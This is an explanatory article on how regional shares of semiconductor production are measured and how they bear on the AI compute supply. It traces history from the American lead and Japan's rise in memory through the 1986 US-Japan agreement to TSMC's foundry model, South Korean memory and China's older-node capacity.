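# Regional concentration of semiconductor production and the supply of AI compute

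## How chips are made and how a region's share is counted

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, which are made of switches called transistors and the wiring between them. The densest chips have tens of billions of transistors. Chips are used in phones, cars and medical devices, and some of the most expensive ones are used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). World chip sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, according to *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organization of chip companies that collects the industry's monthly shipment figures.

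An American company may design a chip, a Taiwanese factory may make it, and a plant in Malaysia may put it in its casing, so the size of a country's chip industry depends heavily on what one counts. Companies with headquarters in the United States had 53.4 percent of world chip sales in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade association of American chip companies. Factories in the United States had 10 percent of world manufacturing capacity in 2022, according to SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). These figures are compatible because the first counts sales by where the company has its headquarters and the second counts capacity by where the factory is.

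### From design to finished chip

Designers first decide what the chip should do, then describe its circuits in a language that resembles computer code. Specialized software, called electronic design automation (EDA), turns this description into a geometric layout for every layer of the chip. Much of a modern design consists of ready-made blocks, called core IP, that the design company licenses from others. Design produces only files, so it can happen wherever there are engineers and computers.

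Wafer fabrication turns the files into physical chips. It takes place in a factory called a fab, which builds the chips in layers on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are 300 mm across in modern fabs. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then prints the layer's pattern by shining light through a patterned plate or, in the newest machines, reflecting light off one. Etching removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare. For some layers, an ion implanter shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab then cleans the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers.

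A wafer holds many copies of the same chip, and some of them fail. The fraction that works, called the yield, largely determines whether a fab makes money. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of a fab for cutting-edge chips at tens of billions of dollars. It treats the know-how for reaching a workable yield as a further barrier to entry, because a newcomer cannot easily copy it.

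Fabs also differ by process node, the generation of manufacturing technology they use. Nodes are named in nanometers, such as 5 nm and 3 nm. Smaller numbers indicate newer, denser chips, but they long ago stopped matching any particular dimension on the chip. The leading edge is the newest nodes in volume production at a given date. Production at the leading edge now requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Older nodes stay in production for decades because chips for simple tasks, such as raising a car window, don't benefit from 3 nm technology.

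Packaging and testing are the last steps. Workers and machines test the chips, saw the wafer apart, mount each good chip on a base with electrical contacts, seal it and test it again. For most of the industry's history, this was the cheap, labor-intensive part of chipmaking. That is no longer true for AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Advanced packaging joins an accelerator's processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on one silicon base.

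That accelerator contains both main kinds of chip, logic chips that process data and memory chips that store it. WSTS recorded 2025 sales of $299.5 billion for logic and $230.0 billion for memory. It lists microprocessors and similar chips separately from logic, with sales of $84.9 billion. Memory is close to a standard product, and its main makers (Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, Micron of the United States) design their chips and run their own fabs. Intel does the same with its processors. For most other logic chips, a fabless company such as Nvidia, which owns no fab, designs and sells the chip, and a foundry such as TSMC of Taiwan manufactures it.

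### What a fab has to buy

A fab consists mostly of machines made by other companies. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, sorts the main fabrication tools into lithography, deposition, etch and clean, and ion implanters, and treats the tools for assembly, testing and packaging as a separate market. According to the industry association SEMI, chipmakers worldwide spent about $135 billion on equipment in 2025. Taiwan accounted for $31.5 billion of that, South Korea for $25.8 billion, and North America for $10.9 billion, or about 8 percent.

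Those sums show only where the machines went, and SEMI does not track suppliers' shares. The regional pattern is nearly reversed among sellers. Isaacs (2025), in SIA testimony to the US Senate, credited American companies with almost half of the world market for chipmaking equipment and with the lead in chip design, EDA and core IP.

Materials are a smaller market, but running out of one can stop a fab. Making a wafer takes a steady supply of more than 100 chemicals and materials over weeks or months, and missing any of them can seriously delay production, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*. SEMI put the materials market at $73.2 billion in 2025. Taiwan was the largest consumer at $21.7 billion, followed by China at $15.6 billion and South Korea at $11.2 billion.

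### Four ways to count a region's share

The most often quoted figure is a region's share of chip sales, with each sale counted where the seller has its headquarters. For 2024, SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025) gives the United States 50.4 percent, South Korea 21.1, Europe 9.2, Japan 8.2, Taiwan 6.5 and China 4.5.

Taiwan has the world's largest foundry but only a 6.5 percent share, because sales are credited to the company that sells a chip under its own brand, not to the foundry that makes it. WSTS's *Subscription* terms define a semiconductor manufacturer as a company that controls a chip's design, markets it under its own brand and carries the risk of unsold stock, even if it contracts out some or all of the manufacturing. Nvidia therefore counts as a manufacturer, and TSMC does not when it makes chips to Nvidia's designs. Nvidia's selling price includes what it pays TSMC, and the whole price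 is counted as an American sale.

A region's share of sales can also change when no one has built new fabs. WSTS forecast on December 1, 2026 that memory revenue would grow 344.8 percent in 2026 to $1.02 trillion, out of a world market of $1.803 trillion, according to *WSTS预测* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Memory would rise from 29 percent of all chip sales in 2025 to 57 percent in 2026. Fabs take years to build, so most of this growth must come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products. It will still raise South Korea's share of sales, because Samsung and SK Hynix sell so much memory.

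A second set of figures, the regional tables that WSTS publishes, sorts the same sales by the buyer's region. WSTS's *Green Book v18 Sample* (2019) defines these figures as net billings into each region by "ship-to location". WSTS's dollar amounts for 2025 put Asia Pacific at 55.3 percent of sales, the Americas at 32.2, Europe at 6.9 and Japan at 5.6. Newspapers sometimes wrongly present these percentages as the regions' shares of the chip industry. The public forecast has no separate rows for Taiwan and South Korea, the two places that matter most for AI chips.

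In 2018, SEMI warned that a similar chart showed consumption, not production. Even "consumption" is imprecise, because the *Factbook* notes that its regional data cover only sales to makers of electronic equipment, who then ship the finished products around the world. A chip that goes into a laptop at a Chinese factory counts as a sale to China, even if the laptop is used in Ohio. Before reaching that factory, the chip may also have passed through what SIA (2021) called an intricate chain of distributors and assembly suppliers.

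These numbers are rough and can differ even within one source. The *Factbook*'s text puts China at 24 percent of the 2024 world market, but its chart gives China $185.1 billion out of $630.5 billion, or 29 percent. According to an SIA filing reported by Opportimes (2026), American chip companies earned just over 70 percent of their 2025 revenue from foreign customers, but made 85 percent of their sales in foreign markets when measured by shipment volume.

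Share of capacity measures where chips are made. It is the portion of the world's ability to process wafers that is located in a region, regardless of who owns the fabs, so a TSMC fab in Arizona counts as American capacity. SIA's series covers commercial fabs that process wafers 200 mm across or larger. On that basis, the American share was 37 percent in 1990, before the long shift of factories to East Asia.

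The weakness of this count is that it weights all wafers equally. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month at a node from the early 2000s adds as much to its country's share as one that processes 50,000 a month at 3 nm, though the second makes chips worth many times more and only a handful of companies have ever run such a fab. A country can therefore gain share for years by building old-node fabs without getting any closer to making an AI accelerator. SIA gets around this by separately reporting advanced logic, which it defines as chips below 10 nm. The count also measures capacity rather than output, which falls well below capacity in a slump, and it leaves out packaging.

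An economist would use value added, which is a company's sales minus what it bought from others to make them. Suppose a fabless company pays a foundry $100 for a chip and sells it for $300. The fabless company's value added is $200, minus any other purchases, such as design software. The foundry's is $100 minus its own purchases, such as chemicals and power. Adding up value added along the supply chain counts every dollar once and assigns it to the place where the work was done. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted imported equipment.

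Value added is also the hardest of the four to measure. Companies do not publish it for individual chips, and multinationals have some freedom over which subsidiary books the profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may understate American value added where the hardware comes from abroad, because the income American firms earn on it may not be fully counted as exports of services.

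### One accelerator, four answers

For example, TSMC fabricates the processor for an Nvidia accelerator in Taiwan and packages it there with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a South Korean company. An American cloud company then buys the accelerator for its data centers and rents out the computing power.

| Count | Region that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Sales by seller's headquarters | United States, for the whole price |
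| Sales by buyer's region | The Americas or Asia Pacific, depending on where the accelerator is shipped |
| Wafer capacity by fab location | Taiwan for the processor, South Korea for the memory |
| Value added | Divided between the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and their suppliers |

In the first row, the Korean company's sale of the memory also counts as a chip sale for South Korea. Nvidia's price includes the same memory, so a count that simply adds up company revenues can include it twice.

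In the second row, the region depends on where the server maker's plant is, even though the buyer is American. Accelerators usually go to a server maker before they go to a data center, and WSTS assigns each sale to the region where the chips are shipped. A sale shipped to a plant in Vietnam therefore counts toward Asia Pacific, while one shipped to Mexico counts toward the Americas. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US imports of servers in the first three quarters of 2025 came largely from those two countries. WSTS does attribute much of the boom to the Americas, where it expected sales to more than double in 2026, partly because of cloud companies' spending. How much of that spending is counted under Asia Pacific is unknown.

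The United States has a zero share in the third row, which measures capacity. That share would not change if Nvidia doubled its price or sold no accelerators for a year, because capacity does not depend on sales. The measure is therefore a poor guide to who profits, but it is the best of the four for judging what production would stop if a region's fabs shut down, provided one counts only fabs that can make the chip in question.

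Counting by value added credits the United States with design and Nvidia's margin, Taiwan with fabrication and packaging, and South Korea with memory. The Netherlands, Japan and other countries receive smaller shares for machines and materials. The size of each share for a given accelerator depends on contract prices that the companies do not disclose.

### Where the suppliers' factories are

A region's share of the supply of equipment and materials also depends on whether purchases are counted by the supplier's headquarters or by where the goods are made. On October 9, 2026, SIA published a study of what American chipmakers buy, a market of roughly $27 billion a year. Liang and Wang (2026) reported in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* that 95 percent of those purchases come from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan, but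 only 68 percent of the goods are manufactured or assembled there.

Companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan account for about $25.7 billion a year, while factories in those regions account for about $18.4 billion. So at least $7.3 billion a year comes from American, European and Japanese companies that make the goods somewhere else. A buyer who checks only the company name on the invoice will miss this. The gap may well be larger than the study shows, because the 68 percent includes goods that were only assembled in one of the three regions, possibly from parts made elsewhere.

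Three days after the SIA study, Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, put the Chinese-made share of equipment and materials for American chipmakers at more than 5 percent. That share is small in money terms, but it is a poor guide to how hard the goods would be to replace. Ruberry adds that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

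SIA represents chipmakers and lobbies for public support of the industry, so it has a reason to draw attention to foreign dependence. But in an April 2021 submission, it called rebuilding the whole supply chain inside any one country unrealistically expensive (SIA, 2021).

### Measuring concentration

Buying abroad is not dangerous in itself. Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* argues that the amount a country imports matters less than how few suppliers it imports from. The usual yardstick for this is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

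$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If three companies hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of a market, the index is the sum of their squared shares, 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Squaring gives larger shares disproportionate weight, so if the largest company split into two companies with 30 percent each, the index would fall to 2,800. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so the three-company market is about as concentrated as one with 2.2 equal companies.

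Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scored 1,410, while HBM scored 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. The packaging score reflects one company doing about 90 percent of the work, since 90 squared is 8,100. A high score alone does not prove that a company can dictate terms, because buyers may have substitutes outside the market as the analyst defined it. Akimitsu argues that nobody can build a current accelerator without these steps, which is hard to dispute for lithography and packaging.

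The index works for countries as well as companies. The 2024 shares of sales by headquarters, which range from 50.4 percent for the United States to 4.5 percent for China, give an HHI of about 3,200. Scores by company and by country can differ widely. Five equal companies score only 2,000, but if all five have their fabs on the same island, the score by country is 10,000. Akimitsu uses companies for packaging and lithography but countries for gallium, a metal that scores close to 9,800 because China produces nearly all of it. A fire at one firm's plant could cause a packaging shortage, whereas cutting off most of the world's gallium supply would take something on the scale of an export ban.

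## 1950s to 1990: American lead, Japanese rise and Europe's early factories

The chip industry began at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where physicists built the first transistor in 1947. In 1952 AT&T licensed some forty companies to make transistors, for an advance of $25,000 each, and taught them how. Texas Instruments, the Japanese company that became Sony, and European groups including Philips and Siemens all took licenses. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents to American companies for free and to stay out of most business other than telephony. The company that knew most about transistors therefore left the open market to newcomers such as Fairchild and, later, Intel.

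The newcomers' best early customer was the US government. Chip sales in the United States grew from $39 million in 1955 to $532 million in 1960, when the military and other government buyers accounted for half, according to *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (Hart, 1987). Integrated circuits, which put a whole circuit on one piece of silicon, followed in 1959. They were so expensive at first that the military bought every one sold in 1962. The armed forces and the space program paid higher prices than radio makers would have accepted, and this money financed research. Their orders also gave producers practice, which lowers the cost of making later chips.

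This advantage faded as civilian sales grew. The military share of integrated circuits had fallen to 9 percent by 1978. Irwin (1996) notes in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the new demand came largely from consumer electronics, often made outside the United States, which gave foreign chipmakers an opportunity to enter the market. American companies had meanwhile started moving packaging to Southeast Asia. US tariff rules encouraged this by taxing only the value added abroad when the finished chips returned to the United States.

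### How Japan caught up

Japanese chipmakers grew by supplying chips for calculators, watches and televisions. Consumer electronics still made up 47 percent of Japanese chip demand in 1984, compared with 8 percent in the United States. Battery-powered products need low-power chips, so Japanese companies gained early experience with CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power. By 1974 each company was making one to two million large CMOS chips a month, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Until 1975 the government protected this market with import quotas and a near-ban on foreign investment.

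In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba together for joint research in the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, which ran until 1979. The project received about $200 million in government funds over four years, plus interest-free loans. The companies shared laboratories for manufacturing technology and circuit design but developed their products separately. According to Hart, they spent much of the money on American production equipment, took it apart to learn how it worked, and had Japanese suppliers build improved versions.

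Scholars disagree about how much this mattered. Hart calls the project crucial to Japan's reaching the technological frontier. Irwin considers the government's role modest and points out that in 1986 the US government spent ten times as much as Japan's on chip research, though mostly for defense. This comparison weakens Hart's case less than it seems to, because by the 1980s military chips had little in common with the ones computer makers bought. A smaller sum spent on solving production problems in ordinary memory chips could well have done more for sales.

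Irwin thinks Japan's most decisive advantage was finance. Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chipmakers put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with about 16 percent for American chipmakers. Most Japanese producers were divisions of large electronics groups, each with close ties to a bank that could own shares in the group and hold a seat on its board, so they could keep investing through a slump. Typical American producers were midsized companies that sold little besides chips, and they cut investment when their cash ran short.

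American companies invested cautiously after the recession of 1974–75. When demand surged in 1977 and 1978, they could not make enough dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard chip that holds a computer's working data. Even IBM, which made chips for its own computers, had to buy DRAMs from others. Japanese companies had the capacity and took 40 percent of the market for 16K chips (about 16,000 bits each) by 1979. They kept investing through the next recession too, and by the end of 1981 they had 70 percent of the market for 64K chips.

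Japanese chips were also better. In 1981 a representative of Hewlett-Packard, a large buyer, presented data showing far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers heatedly denied this at first but later conceded it. Hewlett-Packard counted failures among delivered chips rather than measuring fab yield, but defect rates and yields tend to improve together because cleaner and more automated production helps both. Japanese companies had automated packaging at home, while American companies sent their chips to be packaged in countries with cheap labor.

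According to Irwin, the American share of world DRAM sales fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. Among the American companies that sold chips to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the DRAM business.

### How far the shares moved

DRAM was only 7 percent of the American chip market in 1985, so Japan's victory in DRAM is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Later writers credit Dallmeyer's *The United States-Japan Semiconductor Accord of 1986* (1989) with a broader comparison, in which Japan's world share rose from 28 percent in 1978 to 50 percent in 1987 and the American share fell from 55 to 44 percent. Those figures refer to mass-manufactured chips. They can hardly cover all chips, because they leave only 6 percent of the 1987 market for everyone else, and European companies alone had about 11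 percent of total sales that year.

The European figure comes from the market research firm Dataquest. Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) counted sales by the location of each company's main office, and left out companies that made chips only for themselves. Its dollar totals give these shares of world sales, in percent:

| Companies based in | 1981 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
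| North America | 51 | 45 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
| Japan | 35 | 42 | 46 | 48 | 51 |
| Europe | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Japan's share reached 52.1 percent in 1989 and slipped to 49.5 percent in 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

Japan took the lead in 1986, but a good part of the change came from exchange rates. Dataquest converted Japanese sales at each year's exchange rate, and the dollar fell from 238 yen in 1985 to 144 in 1987. Over those two years, Japanese companies' sales grew 82 percent in dollars but only about 10 percent in yen. At the 1985 rate, Japan's share of the 1987 market would have been 36 percent and North America's 48 percent. This calculation overstates the currency effect because Japanese companies earned some of their revenue in dollars. Still, at a steady exchange rate, Japan would have overtaken North America later, or the shift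 would have looked much less dramatic.

The count also leaves out IBM, which was probably the largest chipmaker in the world. Hart reproduces OECD figures for integrated circuits that include chips companies made for their own use. They show the American share of world production almost unchanged, at 68 percent in 1978 and 67 percent in 1985, while Japan's rose from 18 to 27 percent. The OECD published them in 1985, so the figures for that year are estimates, and the American share looks too high. Irwin reports that IBM's output was reputedly nearly 25 percent greater than that of NEC, the next largest producer. Adding that much output to Dataquest's 1985 sales of integrated circuits brings the American share to about 55 percent, which is well below 67 percent but still a comfortable lead.

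### Europe's electronics groups

According to earlier Dataquest estimates that Hart collected, European companies had about 18 percent of world production in 1973, so their decline began well before the trade war between the United States and Japan. Philips of the Netherlands ($1.6 billion), SGS-Thomson ($859 million) and Siemens of West Germany ($657 million) accounted for about three-quarters of Europe's 1987 chip sales. SGS-Thomson, later renamed STMicroelectronics, was formed in 1987 when SGS of Italy merged with the chip business of Thomson of France.

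Philips and Siemens were electrical groups that had started making chips largely to supply their other divisions. Philips built televisions and radios, and Siemens built telephone exchanges and industrial machinery. With guaranteed customers inside the company, their chip divisions had less need to sell to outsiders and designed what those customers wanted, which in Europe often meant chips that could handle high power or high temperatures. Hart credits European companies with strength in power devices, but demand was growing fastest for computer memory and processors, and Europe had no computer industry on the American scale to buy them.

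In-house supply was common in Japan too, so it cannot explain Europe's weakness by itself. Japanese groups used their home market as a base for selling standard memory chips worldwide. European governments backed national champions such as Ferranti in Britain, Thomson in France and Siemens in Germany. Hart writes that by 1987 most observers thought this policy had failed.

Sales by location of company headquarters are a poor guide to what Europe's factories made. Philips had bought the Californian chipmaker Signetics in 1975, and Dataquest credited all of Signetics' revenue to Europe. Conversely, American companies had long-standing plants in Europe, protected by a tariff that kept out Japanese imports, and Dataquest counted their output as American.

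### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

The slump of 1985 made competition between American and Japanese chipmakers a diplomatic issue. Chipmakers had invested about $6 billion in new plant in 1984, just before demand fell, and the price of a 256K DRAM dropped from $38 in January 1984 to $2.10 two years later. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that American chip companies lost more than $1 billion and 55,000 jobs in 1985. In June 1985, SIA petitioned the US government over access to the Japanese market, and Micron filed a complaint accusing Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad at less than fair value.

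US officials found dumping by comparing prices in America with a constructed price that included production costs and a profit of at least 8 percent. This method did not show that Japanese companies were selling at a loss, and the one company that supplied verifiable profit figures for 64K DRAMs had earned more than 8 percent. Low prices in a slump also did not require a plot, because most of a chip's cost is in research and the fab, so any producer with idle capacity has a reason to keep selling as long as the price covers materials and labor.

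Japan signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986 under threat of heavy duties. Each Japanese exporter had to report its costs to the US Department of Commerce, which set a minimum American price for that company every quarter. These minimums applied mainly to DRAMs and to EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Japan also agreed to monitor export prices to other countries, because cheap chips elsewhere would have encouraged computer makers to leave the United States.

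The second part of the deal concerned sales in Japan, where foreign companies had 8.5 percent of the market. The public text promised only better access. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognized the American industry's expectation that the foreign share would reach slightly more than 20 percent within five years, and considered that this "can be realized." American officials treated this as a commitment, but Japanese officials denied that it was one.

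MITI could not order companies to charge more, so it pressed them to produce less. Japanese chips were still sold in other Asian markets below the floor prices. The CIA lured sales agents of one Japanese company into such a deal in Hong Kong, and American negotiators then showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. In April 1987, President Reagan retaliated with 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, including computers, televisions and power tools. He exempted chips because American computer makers needed them. The administration had imposed the tariffs on $135 million of these imports in response to dumping, and it lifted them by November. The tariffs on the other $165 million, imposed over lack of access to the Japanese market, stayed in force until the two countries renewed the agreement in 1991 without the price floors.

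The federal government also paid for research. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, had proposed the consortium that became Sematech, which aimed to improve American manufacturing methods. From 1988 the Department of Defense gave it $100 million a year for five years, and member companies also contributed. The idea came partly from the VLSI project, but more from military alarm about dependence on Japan. In December 1987, Hart doubted that it would work, partly because its planners had brought in the equipment makers late.

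### Did the American response work?

Most of the economic evidence on memory chips is against the price floors. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that they harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The floors guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese by his count. They also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips for less than their American rivals could.

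The price of a 256K DRAM in the United States rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although DRAM prices normally fall fast. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in computer demand combined with production cuts that MITI had induced, so the 1986 U.S.-Japan semiconductor agreement was only partly responsible. Japanese companies made an estimated $1.2 billion on the next generation of DRAMs in 1988 alone. Irwin also cites a rough calculation by Hufbauer and Elliott that the agreement gained American chipmakers $260 million and foreign chipmakers $835 million, and cost American buyers $1.2 billion.

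Some critics went much further. Bartl wrote in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the deal had crippled the American electronics industry. Johnson (1996) wrote in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* that it had nearly destroyed the computer industry. These claims are hard to reconcile with American computer shipments of nearly $60 billion in 1989.

The agreement did help two American companies. DRAMs supplied as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But no company that had left DRAM came back. Several chip and computer companies planned a joint producer called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed within a year because too few buyers would commit money or orders. South Korean companies, which the price floors did not cover, used the high prices to speed up their entry into memory.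 Samsung's chip sales rose from $170 million in 1986 to $905 million in 1988, according to Dataquest.

The best argument for the policy comes from EPROMs, which were under the same price floors as DRAM but had no price spike in 1988. Irwin's explanation is that Intel, Texas Instruments and other American companies had never left the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had much less power over the price. Flamm (1993) examined the fear behind the policy, that Japanese companies would drive out competitors and then use their monopoly to overcharge. The contrast between the two chips suggests that this fear had some basis, and that buyers benefited when American producers stayed in a market. Price floors were not necessarily a good way to keep them there, particularly in DRAM, which most of them had already left.

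The market-access target was more successful. The foreign share of Japanese chip purchases reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, though it was back near 18 percent by mid-1993. Irwin attributes the increase to MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American presence in Japan, and finds little support for the idea that Japanese demand had shifted toward American specialties. A weak Japanese economy also helped.

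American companies regained first place in world chip sales in 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or in 1993, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The museum credits Sematech and other joint efforts with the recovery. American companies had already retaken the lead in equipment sales in 1991. The timing is consistent with Sematech having helped, but the recovery may have had other causes, and Sematech was small in an industry that shipped more than $25 billion of chips a year from American plants.

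Microprocessors, which the price floors did not cover, helped lead the recovery and made Intel the largest chipmaker. Intel had given up DRAM in the slump of 1985 and never went back. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the independent American chipmakers, including Intel, "too fragmented" to face Japan and urged them to consolidate. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) dispute that diagnosis.

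## 1987 to 2020: factories shift to Taiwan, South Korea and China

From the late 1980s, more and more new American chip companies were fabless and relied on foundries, usually in Taiwan, to make their chips, and the American industry did not consolidate. During the 1990s, American companies' share of world chip sales recovered to half, while the United States' share of world manufacturing capacity kept shrinking.

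### From RCA's process to TSMC

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring foreign technology to local companies. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, the plan for chips came out of talks between Y.S. Sun, a minister, and Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. They decided that Taiwan would have to acquire American technology and that Chinese engineers at American companies could help.

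ITRI signed a licensing agreement with RCA on March 5, 1976, Taiwan Today reports. RCA supplied a process with features of 7.5 microns, or 7,500 nanometers. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) says that ITRI's advisers wanted more than a ready-to-run production line, so ITRI built a demonstration factory that could make chips for sale. Some officials and engineers objected that a public institute should create good conditions for innovation and not manufacture chips itself. Robert Tsao, who later ran the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, recalled in an interview for the Computer History Museum (2012) that ITRI sent staff to America to learn the whole technology while it built the plant in Taiwan.

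UMC was an early ITRI spin-off, and TSMC followed in 1987. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had run Texas Instruments' chip business before becoming ITRI's president in 1985. He proposed a company that would only manufacture chips for others, but the industry was in a slump and few investors were interested. According to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026), TSMC started with $145 million in capital. The Taiwanese government took 48.3 percent, Philips 27.6 percent, and other investors the remaining 24.1 percent.

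RCA's process was eleven years old by the time TSMC was founded, so RCA contributed mostly indirectly, through the workers who had learned on it. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* credits Philips with supplying capital and newer technology, and ITRI with supplying the staff and their training. Philips also bought chips from TSMC and installed its first chief executive, James Dykes, according to SemiWiki.

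### The foundry model

Companies had made chips for one another before 1987. Chip History's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* describes this work as a side business that chipmakers used to fill idle capacity. A small design company had to hand its layouts to a supplier that might sell competing chips, and in a boom the supplier would want the capacity back for its own products. TSMC had no products of its own, so it had no reason to copy a customer's design or put its own chips first.

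The split also depended on design software. A foundry can give every customer the same design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires, along with models of how its transistors behave. Designers anywhere can then draw a chip that the fab can make. Chip History credits Chang with seeing that this made two separate industries possible.

Foundries also carry less risk than a company that builds a fab for its own chips. If that company's main product fails, its fab stands half empty while most of the costs continue. A foundry that loses orders from one customer can fill the capacity with orders from others. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a study by SIA and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), lists this pooling of risk as one reason many American companies gave up manufacturing,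 along with lower costs and larger government incentives abroad.

A few fabless companies, such as Xilinx, existed before TSMC and relied on other chipmakers' spare capacity, but TSMC made starting one far easier. Fabless companies had revenues of $50 billion by 2007, according to a speaker at the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007). That was about a fifth of world chip sales. The speaker credited TSMC with all of this revenue, which overstates its role.

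### South Korea's entry into memory

South Korea's Samsung and Hyundai Electronics, the forerunner of SK Hynix, instead sold standard memory chips under their own names, in direct competition with Japanese companies. Both entered the DRAM business in 1983, Samsung with a chip design licensed from Micron. Like their Japanese competitors, they belonged to large groups that could cover years of losses on chips. High DRAM prices in 1988 then helped them expand.

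Buyers choose memory chips largely on price, so the producer with the lowest costs has a large advantage. Costs fall with practice, because engineers gradually find out what ruins wafers and fix it. A simple model of this learning curve is

$$c(n) = c(1)\,n^{-b}$$

where c(n) is the cost of the nth chip and b describes how fast costs fall. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 percent, b is about 0.32, and a company that has made four times as many chips as its competitor has costs 36 percent lower.

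Chang had used the same idea at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s, with BCG as his consultants. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he says the company cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it, and kept gaining market share, although many people thought the price cuts were foolish.

The equivalent strategy for memory makers was to keep building fabs during slumps, as Japanese producers had done in the 1970s. A fab takes around two years to build, so a company that starts one when prices are low has new capacity when prices recover. It also gains production experience before competitors that waited.

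This strategy can also bankrupt a company. Hyundai Electronics bought the chip business of its Korean competitor LG in 1999, took on heavy debt, and ran into the slump of 2001. Renamed Hynix, it survived because its creditors repeatedly rescued it. The United States and the European Union treated these rescues as subsidies and put duties on its chips in 2003. SK Group took control in 2012. Two competitors became insolvent, Qimonda of Germany in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012. Persisting through downturns therefore depended partly on having lenders who would accept losses for long enough.

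South Korea still specializes in memory. According to the OECD, almost 80 percent of its wafer capacity in September 2025 was at nodes from 6 nm to just under 22 nm, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory there. Its fabs could process 4.58 million wafers a month (in 200 mm equivalents) for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage. China was second, with 2.37 million.

### China's growth in older nodes

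China had 2 percent of world capacity in 2000 and 24 percent in 2022, by SIA's count. Much of this growth came from foreign companies. Varas and colleagues estimated in 2020 that multinationals owned 75 percent of the capacity in China. The research firm Knometa estimated that foreign companies produced roughly half of the wafers made there in 2021, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe makes just 5% of global wafers, says Knometa*. SK Hynix alone had 17 percent of China's capacity. Knometa counts only integrated circuits, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates of the foreign share.

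Chinese companies had only 4 percent of world integrated circuit sales in 2021, mostly from fabless companies, according to van Gerven's *Europe claims 6 percent of global IC market*.

The new fabs mostly made chips at older nodes. According to SIA, in 2022 China had 33 percent of world capacity for logic chips at 28 nm and older, 6 percent at 10 to 22 nm, and almost none below 10 nm. Local demand for such chips was high because Chinese device makers bought about a quarter of the world's chips. The state also helped with land, cheap loans, and direct investment. Varas and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that government support for the four largest Chinese chip manufacturers exceeded 20 to 30 percent of their revenues in 2014–2018.

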